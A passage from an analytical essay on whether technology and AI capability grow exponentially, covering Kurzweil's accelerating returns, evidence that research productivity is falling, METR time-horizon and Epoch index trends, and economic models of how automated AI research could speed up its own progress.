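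Kurzweil's next premise is that any single method follows an S-curve, and that engineers move to another as it nears its limits. He counts five methods in computing: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the last of these, and he expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

He then argues that growth is faster than exponential, because success attracts money. In his plot of 49 machines, speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. Moravec (1998), in *Figure from ROBOT*, had found much the same with 150 computers.

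Kurzweil's model makes computing power proportional to W, the knowledge of how to build computers. Computing adds to W in proportion to its power and to N, the amount spent on it, so

(dW/dt)/W = kN

If spending is constant, knowledge grows exponentially. If spending grows exponentially, so does the growth rate of knowledge, and the result is a double exponential. (The solution Kurzweil prints is a different curve, with t² in the exponent, but the formula he fits to the data is a true double exponential.)

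Finally, Kurzweil extends the argument from computing to all technology. He estimates that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade and that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. A constant doubling time of ten years would give about 14,800 years. His figure is higher because he expects the doubling time to shorten.

The evidence for this last step is weak. To show that progress as a whole is speeding up, Kurzweil lists milestones such as the first cells, the Cambrian explosion, *Homo sapiens*, fire, the wheel and the World Wide Web. The gaps between them shrink, but nobody has a rule for what counts as a milestone, and people remember recent events in more detail. Suppose someone lists one important event from about 10,000 years ago, one from 1,000, one from 100 and one from 10. The gaps shrink tenfold each time, whatever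 the true pace of invention. A writer in 1700 could have made a similar list that showed progress accelerating up to 1700.

Computing is also a poor guide to other technologies. Of Farmer and Lafond's 53 improving technologies, five fell in cost by 30% or more a year: DNA sequencing, hard disks, transistors, memory chips and laser diodes. The costs of the other 48 fell by at most about 11% a year, and those of milk and aluminium fell by about 2%. Muehlhauser and Rieber write that Kurzweil uses "exponential" loosely, which leads readers to think that all information technologies improve exponentially all the time.

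A more common objection is that the forecasts become absurd. *Appendix L*, an online supplement by the historian Michael Bess, starts with a doubling time of 14 years and halves it with each doubling. After 15 doublings, which take about 27 years, progress doubles in about eight hours. The objection is fair against literal hyperbolic growth, but Kurzweil's formula for computing accelerates much more slowly. Its growth rate rises by about 1.2% a year, so the doubling time takes 57 years to halve.

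A more serious weakness is that the model itself, with N as the research effort, assumes improvements never get harder to find. Kurzweil's equation is then the idea production function with β = 0. For any β above 0, if spending grows at a steady rate n, growth settles at the constant rate n/β, and the double exponential becomes an ordinary exponential. The argument therefore depends on whether research gets harder, which can be measured.

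### How much research each improvement takes

Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the percentage growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. They estimate that number by dividing research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers, so that higher salaries don't count as additional research.

For Moore's law, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" adds up the research budgets of more than 35 companies. For conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba, it counts only part of the spending, based on the share of their patents that concerned semiconductors. Chip density kept doubling about every two years, but by 2014 this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity had fallen by a factor of about 18.

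College wages may understate the cost of a researcher of constant quality, because less talented people now go to college too. The *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019) therefore assumes that the relevant wage grew by an extra percentage point each year. This lowers the estimated growth in research effort, so the declines in the table are one point a year smaller than in the main estimates.

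| Case | Period | Change in research productivity per year | Years to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | −4.1% | 17 |
| Moore's law | 1971–2014 | −5.8% | 12 |
| US agriculture | 1970–2007 | −2.7% | 26 |
| Corn yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | −8.9% | 8 |
| Corn yields, with crop protection research | 1969–2009 | −5.2% | 13 |
| Wheat yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | −5.1% | 13 |
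| Cotton yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | −2.4% | 29 |
| Cotton yields, with crop protection research | 1969–2009 | +2.3% | – |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | −2.5% | 27 |

Average yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, a growth rate of about 1.3% a year. Research spending grew much faster, so research productivity fell in nearly every case. Cotton is the exception when the research effort includes crop protection.

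For drugs, Bloom and colleagues counted the new compounds that the US Food and Drug Administration approved each year. The number hardly rose for decades while research effort grew ninefold. Research productivity had fallen by a factor of 11 by 2007, but approvals then picked up, reducing the overall decline to a factor of 5 by 2014. Counting compounds gives a minor drug the same weight as a major one, so for medicine Bloom and colleagues rely mainly on the years of life saved from particular diseases, compared with the number of papers or clinical trials. A later OECD chapter reports that, by this measure too, a constant research effort achieves less and less.

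Research productivity fell across the whole economy as well as within individual fields. The economy-wide figure includes new fields, so the decline was not offset by researchers moving to fields where progress was easier, as some surely do. Research productivity also fell within companies, which can switch to new products. Bloom and colleagues found that it fell by 10% a year when they measured output by sales, and by 3% a year when they used sales per employee.

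Some technologies advance much faster than others, so the yearly declines don't directly show how fast ideas get harder to find. The difficulty parameter β corrects for this. With λ = 1, it is the yearly decline in research productivity divided by the technology's growth rate. For Moore's law that is 5.8 divided by 35, or about 0.2. For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues get 2.5 with this wage adjustment. Each doubling of chip density therefore reduced research productivity by about 13%, while a doubling of total factor productivity (TFP) would reduce it by more than 80%. By this measure, ideas got harder to find much more slowly in chips than in the whole economy, although research productivity fell faster per year in chips.

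### Whether growth rates are the right measure

Critics object that Bloom and colleagues compare a percentage growth rate with an absolute number of researchers. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions this benchmark. The Roots of Progress makes the same point, citing the blogger Scott Alexander's calculation that if US growth had risen in proportion to the number of researchers since 1930, it would now be 50% a year and the average income would be $50 million. Similarly, people don't expect a start-up to sustain its percentage growth without hiring more people.

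One way to test this objection is to measure progress in absolute amounts. Absolute progress per researcher is proportional to A^(1−β), so it falls as technology advances if β is above 1 and rises if β is below 1. The objection changes the answer for chips, where β is 0.2 and each researcher today adds far more transistors to a chip than one in 1971 did.

Philippon found that US total factor productivity has grown by about the same absolute amount every year since 1947, while research effort has grown by about 4.3% a year. Progress per researcher across the whole economy has therefore fallen by about 4% a year, even when progress is measured in absolute terms. The Roots of Progress agrees that problems get harder but argues that this doesn't explain the recent slowdown in growth, because research productivity was already falling in the early twentieth century, when growth was fast.

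### Whether discoveries have become less disruptive

A fall in research productivity could mean that discoveries have become smaller, or only that they take more research effort. In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk examined 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents for a change in the discoveries themselves.

They used a citation measure called the CD index. A disruptive paper makes earlier work obsolete, so later authors should cite it without citing the papers it built on. Let a be the number of later papers that cite only the new paper, b the number that cite both it and its references, and c the number that cite only its references. Then

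CD = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

If six later papers cite only the new paper, two cite both and two cite only the references, the index is (6 − 2)/10 = 0.4. It ranges from −1 to 1. Between 1945 and 2010, the average index for papers, measured five years after publication, fell by more than 90% in every broad field. The number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same while the total grew, so their share fell.

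Holst and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, attributed the reported decline to database records that list no references, which are more common among older papers. Most of the original documents do contain references. When a record lists none, no later paper can be counted as citing them, so b and c are zero and the paper scores exactly 1 if it is cited at all. Holst and colleagues also showed that the decline appears even when the citations are randomly rearranged.

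Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that a statistically significant decline remains after removing the records, and that other measures of disruption show it too. Petersen and colleagues (2024) raised a separate problem in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation*. Reference lists have grown longer, so a later paper is more likely to cite both a discovery and its predecessors, which lowers the index even if the discoveries are just as important.

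The near-total collapse in the original charts therefore looks mostly like an artefact, though a smaller decline may be real. The case for falling research productivity doesn't depend on that decline, because it uses chip densities, crop yields and drug approvals, which are measured without citations.

### What happens if research effort stops growing

MIT IDE (2017), a research brief on the study by Bloom and colleagues, compares ideas to oil. Forecasters kept predicting that oil would run out, and companies kept finding more, but each new source cost more to extract. The amount of oil people get therefore depends on how much they are willing to spend.

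Steady exponential progress in chips has needed exponential growth in research effort. An 18-fold increase over 43 years is about 7% a year. With β at 0.2, the steady growth rate λn/β is then about 35% a year, which is Moore's law. If effort stopped growing, the growth rate after t years would be

g(t) = g₀ / (1 + βg₀t)

where g₀ is the rate at the start. Chip density, which doubles every two years at first, would take about four years to double after 14 years and six years after 28. Over 50 years, and ignoring physical limits, density would rise about 1,800-fold instead of 40-million-fold. For the whole economy, with a β of 3 and initial growth of 1.4% a year, TFP would rise by 46% over the same period instead of doubling.

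Research funding is easier to keep increasing than the number of researchers. The Roots of Progress notes that if a country spends a constant share of its output on research, its research budget grows as fast as its economy. The number of researchers in OECD countries, which are mostly rich, rose 3.4-fold between 1981 and about 2015. With China and Russia included, it rose 1.9-fold between 1994 and 2015, or about 3% a year. Both increases were much faster than population growth, so they depended on a rising share of people going into research, and that share can't rise forever. The Roots of Progress suggests that higher birth rates, biologically enhanced intelligence or AI might then make up for the missing researchers.

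## Whether AI capability is growing exponentially

METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of AI capability, has grown exponentially since 2019, and faster since 2024. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) also began rising faster in 2024, although progress on its scale looks linear both before and after the change. As with computer chips, the inputs to AI grew exponentially during the same years.

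### How METR measures the time horizon

METR's suite has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with clear instructions and an automatic check of the solution. METR times contractors with about five years' experience on each task and uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid human times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

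Each AI model attempts every task six times. METR then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b log₂ t

Here a reflects the model's ability, and b is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(a/b). At 80% the left side is 1.39, so the horizon is much shorter. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% but about one hour at 80%. The models' release dates don't enter the calculation, so the method doesn't build in exponential growth over time.

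A two-hour horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours, not that it can work alone for two hours. Its chances also vary between tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who were new to the work. On tasks taken from METR's code, METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as the contractors.

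### How the ECI combines benchmarks

A single benchmark covers only a few years of progress, because early models score near 0% and later ones near 100%. To join many benchmarks together, Epoch AI estimates a capability C for every model, and a difficulty D and slope s for every benchmark, so that the scores fit this formula as closely as possible:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

With a slope of 1, a model two units above a benchmark's difficulty scores 88%, and a model one unit below it scores 27%. The fit can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models link them. Epoch AI fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) reports that the index uses about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, but the typical model has results on fewer than half of the benchmarks.

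This table combines ECI scores from Epoch AI with horizons from METR (2026). The ranges in brackets show the uncertainty.

| Model | Released | ECI | 50% time horizon, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 (115–133) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 142 (138–143) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147 (144–149) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 (fixed) | 214 (117–480) |
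| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150 (147–153) | 320 (170–729) |

### How fast the two measures have risen

In March 2025 METR estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, using a larger set of tasks with more long ones, it estimated a doubling time of 131 days (with a range of 107 to 161) for models released since 2023, and 89 days for those released since 2024. Commentators often use a figure of three and a half to four months, which lies between these two estimates. A seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 in a year, a 131-day doubling time by about 7, and an 89-day one by about 17.

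Some of the change in the measured growth rate came from the choice of tasks. METR's old task suite gave a doubling time of 165 days for the period since 2023. The new suite lowered the estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the growth trend steeper.

Errors in the human times affect the trend less than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for failed attempts and for tasks with few or no successful ones. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR's stronger contractors had taken the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

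Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and that the horizon began to grow 40% faster in October 2024. A 40% increase would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months, a smaller acceleration than METR's latest figures suggest. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had estimated doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. All these estimates point to faster growth, but how much faster depends on the tasks and dates compared.

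### Where the task suite stops working

METR warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had human times for five of those. When a model succeeds at nearly every task, there are few failures from which to estimate the task length at which it would succeed half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that the estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours.

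The fitted curve can also give a model a shorter horizon when it passes more tasks. Lewis describes editing the data so that Opus 4.6 passes every short task it failed. Its horizon then falls by about 25% instead of rising, because the extra successes make the curve steeper and it crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

The last model METR added to the chart, in May 2026, was an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Estimates for newer models are mostly extrapolations, and the longest task in METR's suite takes about 30 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam cites an estimate of 30 to 40 hours for the strongest models available in November 2026. Benjamin Todd, founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, derived the estimate from Anthropic's version of the ECI.

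METR has since built harder tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented results in November that bear on whether AI can speed up AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new tasks include much longer and more open-ended ones, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

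### What changed in 2024

The most likely cause of the acceleration is reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. Companies train them with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful approaches more likely. The companies also began to use more compute on each answer. Epoch AI can't separate the effects of these changes because they came within a few months of each other. It also estimates that the ECI's acceleration began several months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. The estimate is probably imprecise because it is based on so few models.

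AI researchers had improved AI by a new method, and AI was still too weak to have done much of that research. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, had a horizon of about five minutes on METR's new suite. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd favours an estimate that even the far stronger models of early 2026 made AI researchers 1.6 times as productive. He reckons this would speed up overall progress only about 1.2 times, because research also needs compute. That speed-up is smaller than either acceleration Epoch AI found in 2024. The later acceleration at Anthropic, from October 2025, needs separate evidence, which METR examined in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

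Lewis suggests that the 2024 acceleration may be partly an artefact of the tests. If a model's chance of getting one step right rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on tasks that need 20 correct steps in a row triples, from 12% to 36%. Many benchmarks introduced in 2024 test this kind of multi-step work in coding and mathematics. Lewis estimates that benchmarks from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. The ECI's slopes correct for this only if scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve.

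METR's suite has a similar join, because roughly the shortest quarter of its tasks are single actions and most of the others are longer projects. The two measures may therefore share a distortion, which would make their agreement weaker evidence. Lewis considers this explanation far from proven.

### Whether the units show exponential growth

Lewis found that METR's time horizon rises exponentially with the simple percentage of tasks a model completes, doubling about once for every 6 additional percentage points. Steady gains in that percentage therefore appear as exponential gains in hours. He thinks this is because, in general, the time people need for a task rises exponentially with its difficulty. If so, an exponential rise in the horizon could correspond to linear growth in ability.

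Treating hours as a direct measure of capability also has odd consequences. Lewis gives the 50% horizons of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 as 293 and 719 minutes. The gain of 426 minutes is larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon, so a single new version would count as a bigger advance than all previous AI research combined. On a logarithmic scale the gain is only 1.3 doublings, which seems closer to what people mean by an improvement.

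Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. This could help explain the fast growth in 2024 in particular. The horizon rose about twelvefold in the nine months from GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and much of that rise was within the 2-to-30-minute range. Over the next nine months, it rose fivefold, from 60 minutes to 320. A seven-month doubling time would have produced only a 2.4-fold increase, so the finding can't explain all of the faster growth.

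### Coding, mathematics and other work

Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, and companies have concentrated on coding and mathematics. Epoch AI tested four measures for acceleration and found it in the ECI, the horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks, but not in WeirdML. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working machine-learning code without outside tools, conditions for which companies have done less training. But it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect.

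METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different horizons. Models also do much worse when people judge the whole piece of work than when an automatic check scores it. In METR's November tests, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even within AI research, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents completed only 46% of two-to-four-hour internal tasks in October 2026, although benchmark horizons were by then much longer.

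These results show limits on what models can do but are weaker evidence about growth rates. A skill can start far behind coding and still improve exponentially. Showing exponential improvement would require several years of comparable measurements, which exist for few kinds of open-ended work.

### Growth in compute and spending

Training compute has historically grown three- to fourfold a year, according to Whitfill and colleagues. The horizon's long-run growth is about 3.3-fold a year, so it has grown roughly in proportion to compute. Because the two grew together, the record contains little evidence of what would happen with constant compute. Researchers were also improving their methods, so the match doesn't prove that compute caused all the gains.

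Revenue helps pay for this expansion. Todd calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so part of the rise in the combined rate came from Anthropic's growing share of the total.

Compute also grew because its price fell by about 30% a year, so the same budget bought roughly 1.4 times as much each year. But in early 2026 the price rose by about 30% in four months. If prices stopped falling, companies would have to increase their budgets faster to keep compute growing at the same rate.

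### Exponential, super-exponential or a temporary burst

For models released between 2019 and March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted the horizon much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. Epoch AI later tested how well eight kinds of curve, fitted to data from 2023 onwards, predicted results up to six months ahead. Across the three measures that accelerated, two separate straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models starts higher and is two to three times as steep. Epoch AI puts the horizon on a logarithmic scale, so for that measure the two lines mean one exponential followed by a faster one. Several curves that keep bending upwards did nearly as well, so the data don't rule out super-exponential growth.

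The case for super-exponential growth is that general skills, such as planning and correcting mistakes, might carry over from tasks of several weeks to tasks of several months. Each further doubling would then be easier. A reader of Todd's post objected that a junior programmer who can finish a multi-week task can't necessarily lead a project lasting years.

Mythos Preview briefly looked like evidence that AI progress was accelerating. On Anthropic's index it represented about six months of progress in two months, but outside estimates put it roughly on trend for the whole industry. Todd thought chance, catching up with competitors or an unusually large training run were more likely explanations than a lasting acceleration. He expected the model to have an 80% horizon of about six hours, but Naam says METR's chart shows four.

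If the speedup is a temporary burst, it happened because companies expanded reinforcement learning from a small base. A company that uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount many times over without buying more chips. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of training compute, it can grow only about as fast as the total. The horizon would then go back to doubling every seven months, but it would remain longer than the old trend predicted. After two years of doubling every three and a half months, it would be about 11 times as long as under the old trend.

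This table projects each reading forward from Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025. The doubling times are illustrative.

| Reading | Doubling time | Horizon in November 2026 | Horizon in November 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary burst, already over | 7 months | 17 hours | 57 hours |
| Faster exponential | 4 months | 43 hours | 340 hours |
| Super-exponential | 4 months at first, each doubling 10% shorter | 56 hours | 2,200 hours |

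All three projections for November 2026 exceed the 16 hours at which METR's old suite becomes unreliable. Todd's estimate of 30 to 40 hours is closest to the faster exponential, but it depends on the past relationship between index scores and horizons still holding. The range for Opus 4.5, from 170 to 729 minutes, is wider than the gap between any two of these projections. By November 2027 the gaps are much larger, but measuring them directly would require tasks hundreds of hours long. One human attempt at a 340-hour task takes about two months of full-time work.

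## How AI that does AI research could speed up its own progress

People did nearly all the research that made AI improve faster in 2024. If AI takes over that research, every improvement in AI also adds to the research effort behind the next one. Ord calls any such loop recursive self-improvement, whether people still do almost all the work or none of it, and whether progress explodes, speeds up once or soon fizzles out. The outcome depends largely on how much harder each further improvement is to find.

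### Good's argument and its weakest step

I. J. Good set out the original argument in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It has five steps:

1. People will build a machine that far surpasses every human at all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine can therefore design better machines than people can. Since people designed it, it can design a machine better than itself.
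4. The same is true of the next machine, and of each one after that.
5. Machine intelligence will therefore rise far above human intelligence, in an "intelligence explosion".

Step 4 is the weakest. It depends on what the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls the proportionality thesis, that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. In Chalmers's example of how this could fail, a 10% gain in intelligence leads to a gain of only 5% in the next machine, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine is more intelligent than its designer, but the total gain never exceeds about 21%. There might also be an upper limit to intelligence, or more intelligent systems might not be better designers.

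The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the evidence is against the thesis. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33 million-fold, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. Intelligence did not rise in proportion, as exponential improvements in hardware brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction.

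This is a good reason not to assume that intelligence rises in proportion to hardware. But the result depends on the unit, since a linear gain in Elo points is an exponential gain in the odds of winning. It also doesn't measure how much better a more capable system would be at AI research, which is what matters for whether AI can speed up its own progress.

Chalmers shows that the argument doesn't need a general measure of intelligence. It needs only some ability, such as programming, that helps build systems with more of that ability and also raises other abilities people care about. Recent models of this process use the amount of research work that AI can do. This has a natural unit, because two equally good researchers can do twice as much work as one, even if they don't make twice as much progress.

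### From better software to more researchers

Suppose AI can do every task in AI research as well as a human expert. The size of the AI workforce then depends on compute, C, and on software efficiency, A, which is the amount of work the software gets out of each unit of compute:

L = C × A

If a company's chips can run 1 million AI researchers, and better software halves the compute that each one needs, the same chips can run 2 million.

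The AI research workforce could be very large from the start. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) per day. In one test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which the paper counts as one researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues say the true number could be ten times higher or lower.

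This assumes that expert-level AI will need no more compute to run than current models, but it may need far more at first. Eth and Davidson (2025) note in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that the first such systems might need to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. In that case, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

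The next step is to put this workforce into the idea production function, dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β), with A now standing for software efficiency. Replacing L with C × A gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C is fixed, dA/dt is proportional to A^(1+λ−β). Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A is proportional to A^(λ−β)

Better software increases the number of AI researchers, which raises this growth rate by a factor of A^λ, but it also leaves them harder problems to solve, which lowers the rate by a factor of A^β. The returns to research effort are r = λ/β. If r is above 1, growth keeps accelerating. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if r is below 1, growth slows down. Self-sustaining acceleration with C fixed is called a software intelligence explosion.

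(Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. His threshold is also 1, but his numbers are different. If λ is 0.75 and β is 0.5, for example, his r is 1.25, while λ/β is 1.5.)

Eth and Davidson illustrate the threshold with AI systems that each write one research paper a month. A single system needs two papers, and therefore two months, to double its efficiency. The same hardware can then run two systems. If the next doubling needs six papers, the two systems take three months. If the one after that needs 18, four systems take four and a half months. Progress slows down even though the number of systems keeps growing. If the second doubling instead needs only three papers, it takes a month and a half, and later doublings are faster still. Progress accelerates as long as each doubling needs less than twice as much work as the one before.

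In the next table, the first doubling of software efficiency takes 12 months in every case, and β is 0.5.

| Doubling | Efficiency afterwards | λ = 0.75, r = 1.5 | λ = 0.5, r = 1 | λ = 0.375, r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 times | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 4 times | 10.1 months | 12 months | 13.1 months |
| 3rd | 8 times | 8.5 months | 12 months | 14.3 months |
| 4th | 16 times | 7.1 months | 12 months | 15.6 months |
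| 5th | 32 times | 6.0 months | 12 months | 17.0 months |
| 10th | 1,024 times | 2.5 months | 12 months | 26.2 months |
| Total for ten doublings | | 5.2 years | 10 years | 15.2 years |

With r at 1.5, each doubling takes 0.84 times as long as the one before, and the formula gives infinite efficiency after about 6.3 years. With r at 0.75, each doubling takes about 9% longer than the one before, but efficiency still rises a thousandfold in 15 years, so "fizzling out" can be misleading.

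The ratio r determines whether doublings get shorter or longer. How quickly they do so depends on the difference between λ and β, because each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.2, r is again 1.5, but each doubling is only 7% shorter than the last.

In this model, AI researchers become more numerous but no more intelligent. Ord therefore calls the result a labour explosion, and says nobody has yet properly modelled an intelligence explosion. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on raising their own intelligence whenever that was more useful. But it is a lower bound only if the rest of the model is right, and the model leaves out, for example, the compute that experiments need and any tasks that AI can't do.

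### A one-time speed-up and a self-sustaining one

Replacing a few thousand researchers with millions of AI systems would speed up research even if r were below 1. Eth and Davidson estimated that software efficiency was doubling about every six months in early 2025, and guessed that full automation might cut the doubling time to a month or two. Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on r, so Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, treat the initial speed-up and r as separate parameters.

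A one-time increase in the research workforce speeds up progress only temporarily. Suppose AI multiplies the workforce by ten once and never adds to it again, with λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5 as in the first case in the table. Progress at first becomes 5.6 times as fast, so the first doubling of efficiency takes about two months instead of 12. But problems get harder while the workforce stays the same, so each doubling takes 41% longer than the one before. After two years, efficiency has risen 32-fold and the next doubling takes 12 months again. An r of 1.5 makes no difference here, because the extra efficiency doesn't produce extra researchers.

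Even when the loop is complete, the pace of progress in the early years can be a poor guide to what follows. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, each taking longer than the last, so AI software improves about 30-fold in a bit under a year. They considered this roughly comparable to the overall pace of AI progress at the time, including the gains from extra hardware. In another example, where r is 0.9 and the first doubling takes three days, the first year brings about five years' worth of progress at the 2025 pace, the second year one and a half, and the third about one. If r is 3 and the first doubling takes a month, the doublings get shorter, and the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

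(These examples assume λ = 1. A lower λ would bring all of them closer to an exponential.)

A year of very fast progress would therefore be weak evidence that r is above 1. Shrinking doubling times would be stronger evidence, but only if AI were already doing all the research and compute were roughly constant.

### How researchers estimate r

Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research, by looking at what human effort has achieved. When research effort grows at a steady rate n, technology tends to grow at the rate g = λn/β. Dividing both sides by n gives

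r = λ/β = g/n

So r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson define it almost the same way, as the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done on software doubles. If effort grows exponentially, the yearly effort and the running total grow at the same rate, and the two definitions agree.

The value of r varies widely between technologies. The growth rates given earlier imply an r of about 5 for Moore's law (35% divided by 7%) but only about one third for the whole US economy. AI software therefore needs its own estimate.

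Researchers measure software progress by how much less compute a newer method needs to reach the same result. OpenAI found that the compute needed to train an image recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, which means efficiency doubled every 16 months. For language models, Epoch AI estimated that efficiency doubled about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. Research effort is harder to measure, so Epoch AI estimated it by counting the people who had published papers in a field.

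For computer vision, this method gave an r of 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson also report Epoch AI's central estimates for four other fields: 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. They get an r of about 4 for algorithms in general by dividing a median efficiency gain of 28% a year by the roughly 7% yearly growth in the number of US programmers and computer science graduates. They warn against putting much weight on that figure.

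Their best guess for AI software is an r of about 1 to 4. The upper part of this range comes from two adjustments, each of which could double the estimate. The first accounts for improvements made after a model's main training, and the second for new abilities that efficiency measures miss. Both kinds of progress are real, but they also took research effort. An estimate that includes them should include that effort too, so r may rise by much less than a factor of four.

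Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made newer estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Chan and colleagues report that the central values of these estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% ranges are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so two of the three include values below 1.

The ranges don't include every source of error. Ho and Whitfill also estimated research effort by counting published authors, which treats all authors as equally productive and depends on where one draws the boundary of a field. For example, language models use residual connections, which pass information past some layers of a network. Residual connections came from computer vision, so a count of language researchers leaves out the people who developed them.

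This can make the estimate of r too high or too low. Suppose efficiency grows by 60% a year and the number of counted authors by 50%, so the estimated r is 1.2. If relevant work outside the field grew so fast that total effort rose by 75% a year, the true r is 0.8, which is below the threshold instead of above it. If total effort rose by only 40%, the true r is 1.5.

The measurements also don't match the model, because the estimates for AI mostly use training efficiency, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how much compute each one uses after training. The two kinds of efficiency have sometimes improved together, as in OpenAI's study of image recognition, where the efficiency of running a system doubled every 15 months, slightly faster than training efficiency. But Chan and colleagues say it is unknown whether r is similar for both.

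Finally, compute grew quickly throughout the period, so some of the apparent returns to research effort may be returns to compute. If so, r would be lower than the historical estimates when compute is fixed.

### What an r above 1 would imply

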